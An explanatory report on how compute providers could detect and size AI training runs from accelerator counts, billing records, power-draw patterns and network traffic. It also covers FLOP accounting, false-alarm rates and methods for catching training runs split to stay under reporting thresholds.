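# Detecting AI training from data transfer, GPU counts and power draw: what cloud providers could be required to report

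## What training does to chips, cables and power

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Developers run the largest training jobs on tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Many developers rent these chips from a compute provider, also called a cloud provider. The same chips also do inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers without changing its weights.

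Some laws and proposals place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations. To enforce such a duty, a regulator must first learn that the run exists, and the developer may not report it. The company that owns the machines has traces of the run either way. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers should keep records and check customers' claims on a regulator's behalf, since they already hold much of the relevant data. Three kinds of trace are candidates for mandatory reporting: the data moving between accelerators, the number of accelerators a customer uses, and the electricity those accelerators draw.

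### One training step

A training job repeats the same cycle, called a step or iteration, throughout its run. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this cycle on production clusters. Each step uses a batch of training data, which for a language model is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The cluster usually holds many copies of the model, and each copy receives its own share of the batch.

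In the forward pass, the model processes that share of the data layer by layer and produces predictions. The arithmetic units run at or near their full rate, and the chip draws close to its rated power limit. If a whole copy of the model fits on one accelerator, almost no data needs to cross the network in this phase. The largest models do not fit, so developers split each copy across several accelerators, which exchange intermediate results during the pass.

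The backward pass then starts from the error in the predictions and works back through the layers. For every weight, it computes a gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and power draw stays high. Chips that share a copy of the model keep exchanging intermediate results.

At this point each copy of the model has gradients from its own data only. To keep the copies in sync, the accelerators perform an all-reduce, in which they exchange their gradients and sum or average them so that every copy gets the same result. This exchange happens at every step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of gradients is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. During the exchange, the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power draw falls.

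Last, every accelerator updates its weights using the combined gradient. This takes so little arithmetic that the usual power models of the cycle do not include it as a separate phase, and in the simplest layout it requires no traffic. No accelerator can begin the next step until the exchange has finished on all of them. At longer intervals, the job also saves the model's state to storage, which adds a burst of traffic and another drop in power.

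The all-reduce is one of several ways chips exchange data during training. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) associates it with two ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, copies of the model process different data, and in tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer. A third way, expert parallelism, places specialised parts of the model on different chips and produces an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends something different to every other. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), the chips may be sending gradients, intermediate results, parameters or parts of the optimizer's state (the running averages that steer the weight update), depending on the layout. Training traffic therefore has structure, but there is no single pattern that an observer could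 look for in every run.

Power is simpler, roughly alternating between two levels, high while the chips compute and low while they communicate. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a rated limit of 700 watts for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and an idle draw of about 100 watts. Because all the chips change phase nearly together, their swings add up. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for smoothing the power that a rack of servers draws, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Measurements in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) show the same pattern. As eight servers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the power draw of all eight followed a square wave that dropped at regular intervals.

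The cycle's length varies with the job. Choukse and colleagues give a range from about a second to tens of seconds, and most of the variation in their own power trace lies between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

The depth of the dip is less settled. *EasyRider* reports that an H100's power falls by 80% within milliseconds. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a statistical model of the cycle for studies of grid stability, in which computing takes 55% to 80% of each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, reproduce parameter values from that model which place the low phase about 30% below the peak for a large training run and about 80% below it for a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data). One likely reason for such differences is that engineers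 try to overlap communication with computation, exchanging gradients for some layers while the backward pass is still working on others, which fills in part of the dip. Overlap can also raise the peaks, by up to 25% in the measurements reported in *Characterizing Compute-Communication Overlap in GPU-Accelerated Distributed Deep Learning* (2025). Choukse and colleagues add that most data-parallel jobs still have a significant synchronisation at the end of each step, so overlap makes the dip shallower without removing it.

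### Six operations per parameter per token

The size of a training job is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, derives a good estimate of this number in a few steps, starting from a single layer.

Suppose n tokens enter a layer with p inputs and m outputs. The layer's weights form a p × m matrix B, and the forward pass computes C = A × B, where A is the n × p matrix of incoming data. Each of the n × m entries in C is a sum of p products, so computing C takes n × p × m multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2npm FLOP.

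The backward pass has two products to compute where the forward pass had one. Call the gradient that arrives from the layer above G. Multiplying A (transposed) by G gives the gradients of this layer's weights, which the update needs. Multiplying G by B (transposed) gives the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs in order to continue. Each product costs 2npm, so the backward pass costs 4npm and the two passes together 6npm. Since p × m is the number of parameters in the layer, that is six operations per parameter per token. Summed over all the layers:

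training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Inference runs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, calculates the total compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of GPUs by the speed each achieves and the duration of the run. A GPU count therefore helps in estimating the size of a job.

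Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research institute Epoch AI examined when the two-to-one ratio between the backward and forward passes holds. The first layer has nothing below it, so it can skip the second product, and its ratio is one to one. With very small batches, the weight update adds enough computation that the ratio can reach three to one. For deep networks with large batches, the ratio is close to two to one in both their calculations and their profiler measurements, though they warn that the profiler miscounted some operations. The update is negligible in large batches because Adam, a common update method, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter, while the two passes take 24 million FLOP per parameter for a batch of 4 million tokens.

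The rule of six operations per parameter per token is for dense models, in which every parameter helps process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks, so only the parameters it uses should be counted. The rule also undercounts the work for very long inputs, because it omits the step in which tokens are compared with one another. That step requires as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the input length reaches about eight times the model's internal width, or around 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000. Keeping every intermediate result from the forward pass could take 84 terabytes of memory for a large batch, so developers discard many of them and recompute them during the backward pass. A counter on the chip would include this repeated work and show more than six operations per parameter per token, so a law that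 sets its threshold in FLOP needs to say which operations count.

### Running a finished model

Inference on a language model has two stages. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens together, which is essentially the forward pass of a training step and keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, with a new pass through the model for each token.

Generation uses the hardware differently, because each pass must read the weights from memory again but does only a little arithmetic per request. According to study cards for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* interview, a forward pass takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory reads. With few requests, the memory reads are slower and the arithmetic units sit partly idle, so providers process many requests at once.

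During inference, according to Kimpson and colleagues, reading a prompt is brief and draws more power than generating tokens. Generation happens in steps, but the serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so the work per step keeps changing and the power draw has no steady rhythm. Their description follows from how serving software schedules its work, but they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves.

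Traffic also differs, because inference produces no gradients. Separate copies of a model therefore have no all-reduce to perform and can serve their own users without exchanging data. Heavy traffic between accelerators still does not prove that training is under way, because chips that share one copy also pass intermediate results to each other during inference, and a mixture-of-experts model needs its all-to-all exchange in both inference and training.

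Chips in a training job work in lockstep, so the swing in their combined power draw grows in proportion to the number of chips. Copies of a model serving users run independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel out. Kimpson and colleagues note that the combined fluctuation of M copies grows only with the square root of M. Ten thousand copies would therefore fluctuate about 100 times as much as one copy, while the power draw of ten thousand chips training together swings 10,000 times as much as that of one chip.

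This contrast is clearest in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of a model's later training, mixes both kinds of work, because the model generates answers and then trains on them.

### The metrics and where to read them

The data transfer metric covers the volume, timing and pattern of data that accelerators exchange over the interconnect, which links them within and between servers. It excludes traffic between the data centre and the internet, which Heim and colleagues expected to be low during a large training run.

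GPU count is the number of accelerators available to a customer at a given moment. Multiplying it by the hours of use and the speed of each chip gives the most computation the customer could have done.

Whether a training job's power draw (watts over time) looks steady depends mostly on the sampling interval. Heim and colleagues list fairly constant use of the accelerators as a mark of training, while Choukse and colleagues report violent swings in power. Both can be right, because a job that looks steady when averaged over minutes appears as a square wave when sampled several times a second. Electric utilities typically compare planned with actual consumption over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, which are too long to show a one-second cycle.

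An observer can take readings at several places, from the chip itself up to the invoice.

| Place | Data transfer | GPU count | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Traffic to and from its memory and its host server | One chip at a time | The chip's own reading |
| Server | Traffic among its accelerators, and in and out of the server | Accelerators installed in it | All components together |
| Network switch | Source, destination, volume and timing of traffic between servers | Which servers exchange data with one another | None |
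| Rack | None, unless it has its own switch | Accelerators installed in it | Sum of its servers |
| Building | Data entering and leaving the site | A rough estimate from total power | The whole site, cooling included |
| Billing record | Data entering and leaving, where the provider meters it | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | None |

Readings taken at the chip are the most detailed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs provide as standard, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic on the link to the host server, all sampled once a second. A provider cannot always get these readings, because some customers rent "bare metal", a whole server on which they control all the software. Heim and colleagues point out that the provider finds readings from inside such a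 server hard to collect but still controls the network around it.

Monitoring methods also differ in how much the observer must trust the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features built into the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. Built-in features offer the closest view of what a chip is doing, but an inspector who relies on them must trust hardware that others supplied and usually operate. Inspectors can fit their own taps or meters to existing machines, though the paper lists unsolved technical problems for both. Trust in the hardware matters much more when a government monitors a cloud provider than when the provider monitors its customers.

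### Is it training, how large is it, and whose is it?

A regulator may want to know whether a job is training, how large it is, or who is behind it. Heim and colleagues distinguish these tasks as workload classification, compute accounting and identity verification. A metric that works well for one task may be useless for another.

If a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for three months, the billing record gives the size of the rental and so an upper limit on any training run inside it. But the same bill could come from training one large model, training fifty small ones or answering questions from the public. A fast power meter on the building may pick up the steady cycle of a training job, but if several customers share the building, its readings can't be used to identify whose job it is. Kimpson and colleagues also acknowledge that other loads with a similar rhythm would set off their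 detector. Power draw gives only a rough idea of a job's size, because consumption does not rise in direct proportion to the arithmetic done.

Traffic between servers is good evidence of which machines are working on the same job, which helps establish the job's size when a customer runs several at once. It doesn't identify the customer, so the regulator depends on the checks the provider made when it opened the account. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of what they submit for these checks.

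### Detection rates and false alarms

Counting accelerators only requires keeping records, but telling from power or traffic whether a job is training requires statistical inference, and any method will miss some training and flag some other work by mistake. The detection rate is the share of training that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other work that it flags. Judging a method requires both rates, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

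Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, a program that sorts jobs by their chip readings, detected 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of others when nobody had tried to disguise them. Suppose a provider applied it to 1,000 jobs, of which 10 were training. It would probably catch all 10 but also flag about 30 of the other 990, so only about one in four alarms would be real.

The problem arises because training is rare in the example. If 500 of the 1,000 jobs were training, the same classifier would raise about 495 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so 97% of its alarms would be correct. Rahman and Tajdari's data was closer to this second case, with 867 training runs among 1,404. Providers therefore benefit considerably from first excluding customers too small to matter, as Heim and colleagues recommend, and they need only a GPU count to do this. Overall accuracy, which most papers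 report in their abstracts, can hide the problem completely. In the first example, a method that never raised an alarm would classify about 99% of the jobs correctly.

Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each job a probability of being training, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold that triggers an alarm. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a provider to set a high one to avoid troubling honest customers. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice because of what could follow from reporting an innocent customer to the authorities.

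A false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because 1% of jobs is very different from 1% of five-minute windows. A day has 288 such windows, so a meter with a 1% rate per window would raise about three false alarms a day at a site where no training was happening. Kimpson and colleagues set a separate rate of 0.1% for a run watched over a whole day.

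## What a count of accelerators can show

To send a bill, a provider must know which accelerators it assigned to which customer and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, whereas a customer can change its traffic or power draw by rewriting its software. One multiplication turns the records into an amount of computation:

computation (FLOP) = accelerators × peak speed (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

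Peak speed is the speed the chip's maker advertises, and utilisation is the share of it the job achieves. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training methods that need little communication, uses the same formula to calculate how long a job will take. It divides the job's FLOP by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and the utilisation.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

If each chip achieves 400 trillion operations per second, a round figure that *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) also assumes, reaching a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need about 2,300 hours, or 96 days.

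For NVIDIA's H100, 400 trillion operations per second is about 40% of the advertised 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. Well-run training jobs reach that level. Training for Llama 3.1 reached 38% to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% when estimating the cluster size a known training run needed.

Utilization is much lower in other jobs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training at a steady pace and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% over the run but only about 8% in a middle phase, and attributes the lower figure to how that phase processed and masked its data. If a whole run on H100s stayed at 8%, 69 million chip-hours would produce only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

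No job reaches 100% of an accelerator's advertised peak. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested single chips on nothing but very large matrix multiplications, which are about the easiest work for an accelerator. An NVIDIA A100 reached 90% of its peak, and the AMD processors in the Frontier supercomputer reached 65%.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses 2,000 trillion operations per second for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, about twice its 16-bit speed. Newer chips are faster in every format. In the table, utilisation stays at 40% and only the chip and the format change.

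| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Days on 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 223 million | 309 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 70 million | 98 |
| H100, 8-bit | about 2,000 | 35 million | 48 |
| B300, 16-bit | 2,250 | 31 million | 43 |

The same job takes seven times as many chip-hours in the first row as in the last. Even shorter number formats would widen the range. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists NVIDIA's claim that its Rubin chip performs about 50,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the job would take 1.4 million chip-hours, but it is doubtful that a developer could train an entire model with numbers that coarse.

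A bill shows the type of chip, but not the number format or how much of the chip's peak speed the customer achieved. A newer chip with a much higher peak may therefore deliver little more than an older one. The Beam model was trained on B300s, whose 16-bit peak is more than twice that of an H100. At 21% utilisation, each B300 delivered about 470 trillion operations per second, only slightly more than an H100 delivered for Llama 3.1.

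Published examples differ for the same reason. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second per chip, those H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 of them would be enough. A rule based on chip counts would have to specify an assumed peak speed and utilisation, or providers would reach different answers from identical bills.

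### Chip-hours and H100 equivalents

A count of chips doesn't show how long a customer used them. A customer using 300,000 chips for ten days has the same number of chip-hours as one using 30,000 chips for a hundred days, and could do about as much computation. But if providers reported only the largest number of chips each customer used in a quarter, the first customer's figure would be ten times the second's.

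A chip count also leaves out the type of chip, and the mix changes quickly. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the H100 brought in less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A threshold of 30,000 chips set for the H100 would therefore allow more than twice as much computation a few years later.

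The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by an H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents. After this conversion, the table's A100, B300 and 16-bit H100 rows all come to about 70 million H100-equivalent hours.

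The unit has more than one definition. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses total processing performance, a measure from US export rules that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, based on 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The two definitions can give different results for chips that have improved mostly in 4-bit arithmetic.

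Both use peak speeds, so a B300 at 21% utilisation still counts as more than two H100s. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit reflects differences in real performance imperfectly. The mismatch is worse for inference, because memory often limits how fast a chip generates text. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index for inference that accounts for memory and communication between chips. For a training threshold, though, H100-equivalent hours are clearly better than a bare count, and a provider can calculate them from its bills and the chips' data sheets.

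### An upper limit on what a customer computed

Heim and colleagues define a customer's compute budget as the number of chips it has multiplied by the hours it has them. No single job can have used more than this budget. The customer may have used less, since a provider charges for reserved chips even when they are idle.

A firm upper limit on a customer's compute has to assume full utilisation in the fastest number format. For 30,000 H100s rented for 96 days, full utilisation gives 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. Assuming 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers gives 10^26 FLOP, but this is only an estimate, which a customer with better software could exceed.

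A count of accelerators sets a loose upper limit on a customer's computation, and it works best for ruling customers out. An H100 has an 8-bit peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second, so a customer who uses fewer than 14 million H100-hours cannot reach 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold.

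For large customers, the total usually far overstates the size of the largest job. *Piccolo* (2026) reports about 6,300 accelerator-hours on Alibaba's chips across 647 separate training attempts, which comes to 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP at peak speed. The peak speed came from a specification table in a reposted presentation, so even this number can be hard to establish. Among commercial developers, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most R&D compute spending goes on trying out ideas, generating data and training models that nobody releases. The evidence is thin because Epoch AI had only three companies to compare, two of them Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

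If a developer's bill shows far more computing than its declared training run should need, a regulator has reason to question the developer but little evidence of a hidden run. Suppose a developer declares a run of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the bill shows 20 million H100-hours. The declared run would account for only 9% of the chips' 16-bit peak. Inefficient training could explain a figure that low, since *EngGPT2* had a phase at 8%, and failed experiments could account for the rest of the computing.

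The limit also covers only the chips on the bill, not chips the customer rented elsewhere or computation that went into a model before the customer obtained it. A developer who continues training a published model may produce a system that took far more computation in total than the developer's own bills could account for.

### Serving fleets as large as training clusters

In 2024 Heim and colleagues suggested that a request for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network made it much more likely that the customer intended large-scale training. Such a request is weaker evidence now, because companies also use that many chips to answer users' questions with trained models.

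The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used similar numbers of chips to train a model and to serve its models to users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. According to DeepSeek figures reproduced by Atlas Cloud, serving its models on one day in February 2025 took an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, with eight H800s in each. That is about 1,800 chips on average and 2,200 at the peak, so the serving fleet was at times larger than the cluster that had trained V3.

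DeepSeek also moved chips between uses, running inference on all the servers by day, when demand was high, and returning some of them to research and training at night. A monthly bill for those servers would be the same for any mix of inference and training.

A much larger example followed in May 2026, when Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own use. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* gives the size as over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs and says that the capacity will directly benefit paying subscribers to its Claude models. At 400 trillion operations per second each, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. Converge Digest describes Colossus 1 as suited to training, fine-tuning and inference.

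Company totals support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100 equivalents in December 2025 and divided its computation that year roughly evenly between research and inference. If that split still held in December, about 870,000 H100 equivalents were serving users. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run it knew of, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That many chips could do the same amount of arithmetic in 17 days.

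The comparison has a weakness, because OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites. A conventional training run needs a fast network joining all its chips, but a serving fleet does not. A provider therefore learns more if it records how a customer's chips are connected as well as how many there are. However, Colossus 1 is a single site, and a fast network there is no evidence of what the chips are doing.

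Inference fleets will probably keep growing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for generated tokens is rising much faster than the capacity to supply them. A count of accelerators can still identify the customers who could have trained a very large model, but it is now only weak evidence of which of them did.

### Adding up divided jobs

A developer who wants to avoid a threshold may divide a training run so that every record stays below it, much as some bank customers split large deposits to avoid a report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could catch this by adding the parts back together. They consider parts that run one after another, parts that run at the same time, and training disguised as other work.

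Their argument starts from what providers know and share:

- Fewer than ten providers can host a training run at the frontier.
- Each provider records the hardware, duration, network bandwidth and energy use of every job, and the data going in and out.
- Each provider verifies who its customers are.
- Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using identifiers in place of names.
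- A developer wants to finish a new model within about 18 months.

Providers already do much of the recording and some of the identity checks, but they mostly don't share the results with each other. Seferis and Fist consider the obstacle political, since governments in several regions would have to cooperate. Ansari names the lack of any total across providers as a main weakness of billing records. This gap matters even when customers are honest. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI, so no single provider could calculate Anthropic's total.

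The method can succeed by slowing secret training rather than preventing it. If evasion stretches a run to three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider that safe enough, because they assume the rest of the field will have advanced by then.

The method first sorts jobs by total computation, computation per second and bandwidth between servers. A job above all three thresholds counts as training, a job above only one or two as potentially training, and a job below all three as something else. If a customer declares a job to be training, the provider accepts that. The threshold for total computation has to be low because many small jobs may belong to the same training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 FLOP, about what 1,000 chips perform in 29 days.

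The provider, or the central body, then adds up the computation of a customer's consecutive potential training jobs in a given period and divides the total by the time they took to get an average rate. If either the total or the average rate is too high, an inspector looks at the customer. Jobs that run at the same time are added together only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. Finally, the provider or central body checks combinations of consecutive and simultaneous jobs.

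Measuring the rate of computation makes the method hard to evade, because a developer who keeps each total small by stopping and restarting must still compute quickly to finish within 18 months. Seferis and Fist would set the permitted rate so low that training a frontier model would take three to four years. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second, that limit is roughly 2,000 to 2,600 chips in continuous use.

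The support for the method is a case-by-case argument, without data or an experiment. The argument is convincing for work split into consecutive jobs, because the total is the same however the customer divides it. It is also fairly strong for disguised training. A customer can add misleading activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs, so the job still exceeds at least one threshold.

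Seferis and Fist point out that if a training run is split into parallel jobs, even a thousandth of the usual gradient traffic between copies of the model would stand out, because an ordinary training run sends almost nothing to the outside world. They concede that detection by traffic fails if the parts can train almost independently. The experiments they cite with infrequent exchanges had used four servers of eight GPUs each and models of up to a billion parameters, and at the time they doubted that the results would carry over to frontier models.

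The calculation is done separately for each customer, so accelerators held under different names are added together only if someone discovers that the same organisation is behind them. Heim and colleagues suggest adapting the checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which trace who ultimately owns or controls a company. If those checks miss a connection, the count cannot correct for it.

False alarms deserve more attention. Seferis and Fist prefer to flag too much because only a few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection is a small burden. But a limit of 2,000 to 2,600 chips is close to the size of DeepSeek's serving fleet in early 2025, and any larger inference service would exceed it every day. The method also adds up successive jobs without checking that one continues another, so a laboratory running hundreds of unrelated experiments would look like one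 running a single divided job. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for thousands of customers to exceed the limit. The method is better understood as a way to draw up a possibly long list of customers for closer examination.

The thresholds would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take a third of that next year.

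### Chips outside the rental market

Billing records cover only chips that a provider rents to a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so in principle they appear in these records. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory work mainly on chips that their parent companies own, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its own data centres. Three of the five American developers with the most computing power therefore do much or all of their training on chips they don't rent from an outside provider.

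Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta are large cloud providers, so a duty to report rentals would apply to companies that hold most of the chips, but it would not cover how they use the chips they keep for themselves. Google says that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems.

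Heim and colleagues would close this gap by counting a company that supplies computing power to its own researchers as a compute provider, so that a developer could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. Such a company can count its chips, but it would be both the record keeper and the developer, so its records would lack the main strength of a billing record, which is that the customer cannot alter it. It is also unclear which chips to count. Epoch AI says in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* that it cannot cleanly separate frontier AI work at Google and Meta from core business such as choosing advertisements.

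Outsiders can estimate an owner's computing capacity from power figures, financial filings and studies of individual data centres, but the precision varies. Epoch AI's 90% range is 551,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and about 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind.

Owning and renting also overlap more than they used to. In late 2025, Meta began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in addition to using its own chips, and SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A provider's records could show only a fraction of the chips a developer like Meta uses, and the upper limit calculated from those records would be too low by the number of chips the developer owns.

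## Data transfer in operating clusters

A customer's network traffic may show whether the customer trained a model or served one to the public, which a bill does not show. Companies that run large clusters study this traffic closely, mostly to find faulty cables and overloaded switches, and their papers are good evidence of what a cloud provider can see.

### Bursts among fixed partners

Large clusters often have a separate network for traffic between accelerators. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko et al., 2025) describes such networks as supporting tasks spread over hundreds of thousands of machines. A provider can read the counters on this network to measure the traffic from a customer's job, with little other traffic mixed in.

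Meta (2024) found the traffic in its training clusters awkward to route because it was so unlike ordinary data-centre traffic. It had far fewer flows (streams of data from one machine to another), and they usually repeated predictably. Individual flows were very large, and they switched on and off within milliseconds.

All of this follows from how a training step works. The copies of the model exchange their gradients all at once and send each other little data in between. The developer also fixes at the start which chip holds which part of the model, so the same pairs of chips exchange data at every step.

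*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 512 GPUs at Alibaba Cloud that combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the holder of the next few. The network's design allowed each GPU about 64 partners, but each exchanged data with only nine. Mixture-of-experts models had a different but still sparse pattern of partners.

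*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) reports that in production clusters, traffic is so uniform across the ports of a switch that any imbalance points to a fault. This uniformity comes from adaptive routing, which spreads data over all available network links, so heavy inference traffic would probably look just as even. Uniform traffic is therefore likely to be weak evidence of training.

### Thirteen gigabytes per chip

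A model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each copy has 810 GB of gradients to combine with those of the other copies at every update. If the developer spreads each copy over 128 chips, each chip holds about 6.3 GB of gradients.

A common way to combine gradients is a ring all-reduce. The chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies pass partial sums around a ring, then pass the finished sums around it. Each chip therefore sends about 13 GB, nearly twice the size of its share of the gradients, and receives the same amount.

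Text requires very little data transfer by comparison. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits can identify any one of them, and 1,000 tokens take about 2 KB.

A link of 400 gigabits per second can send 13 GB of gradients in about a quarter of a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a time of 6.2 seconds per update, in a calculation based on Llama's training. At full speed, the links would therefore carry gradients about 4% of the time. A meter that averaged over five minutes would show a steady 16 gigabits per second from each chip and no bursts. As with power, whether the bursts are visible depends on how often the meter takes a reading.

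### Finding jobs in one minute of records

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) showed how much of a training job a provider can reconstruct from network data alone. A team from Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built the system to diagnose slow jobs. It has run since October 2024 on a production training platform with hundreds of internal users and partner companies. The platform's engineers know which servers each customer rents, but not how many jobs the customer runs on them or how the customer divides the model.

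The network switches copy parts of the passing packets to a separate storage server. This produces a record of each flow, with its start time, source, destination, size, duration and the switches it passed through. The system needs no access to the customer's code, and it works in four stages:

1. It puts any two chips that exchange data into the same group and merges groups that share a chip. Traffic inside a server never reaches a switch, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.
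2. It divides each pair's traffic into training steps. Flows within a step follow one another closely, with a longer gap before the next step, and a statistical test for sudden changes finds the boundaries.
3. It works out what each pair is exchanging. Pipeline traffic consists of flows of one size, while an exchange of gradients breaks up into flows of several sizes. The system then corrects mistakes by using the fact that if chip A combines gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same exchange.
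4. It marks the end of each exchange of gradients as the end of a step and draws up a timeline for every chip.

The system found 19 training jobs in one minute of records from a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the team checked them by hand with the internal users who ran them. On five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it identified the type of traffic correctly for every pair, again from one minute of data. Without the correction in the third stage, accuracy was 96%. For another job on 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's records by less than 0.3%.

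These results are very good, but they don't measure how well the system distinguishes training from inference. Jiang and colleagues assumed that the platform ran training jobs, and their method has no category for anything else. If a customer had run a large inference service across several servers, the first stage would have listed it as a training job.

### Byte counters read once a second

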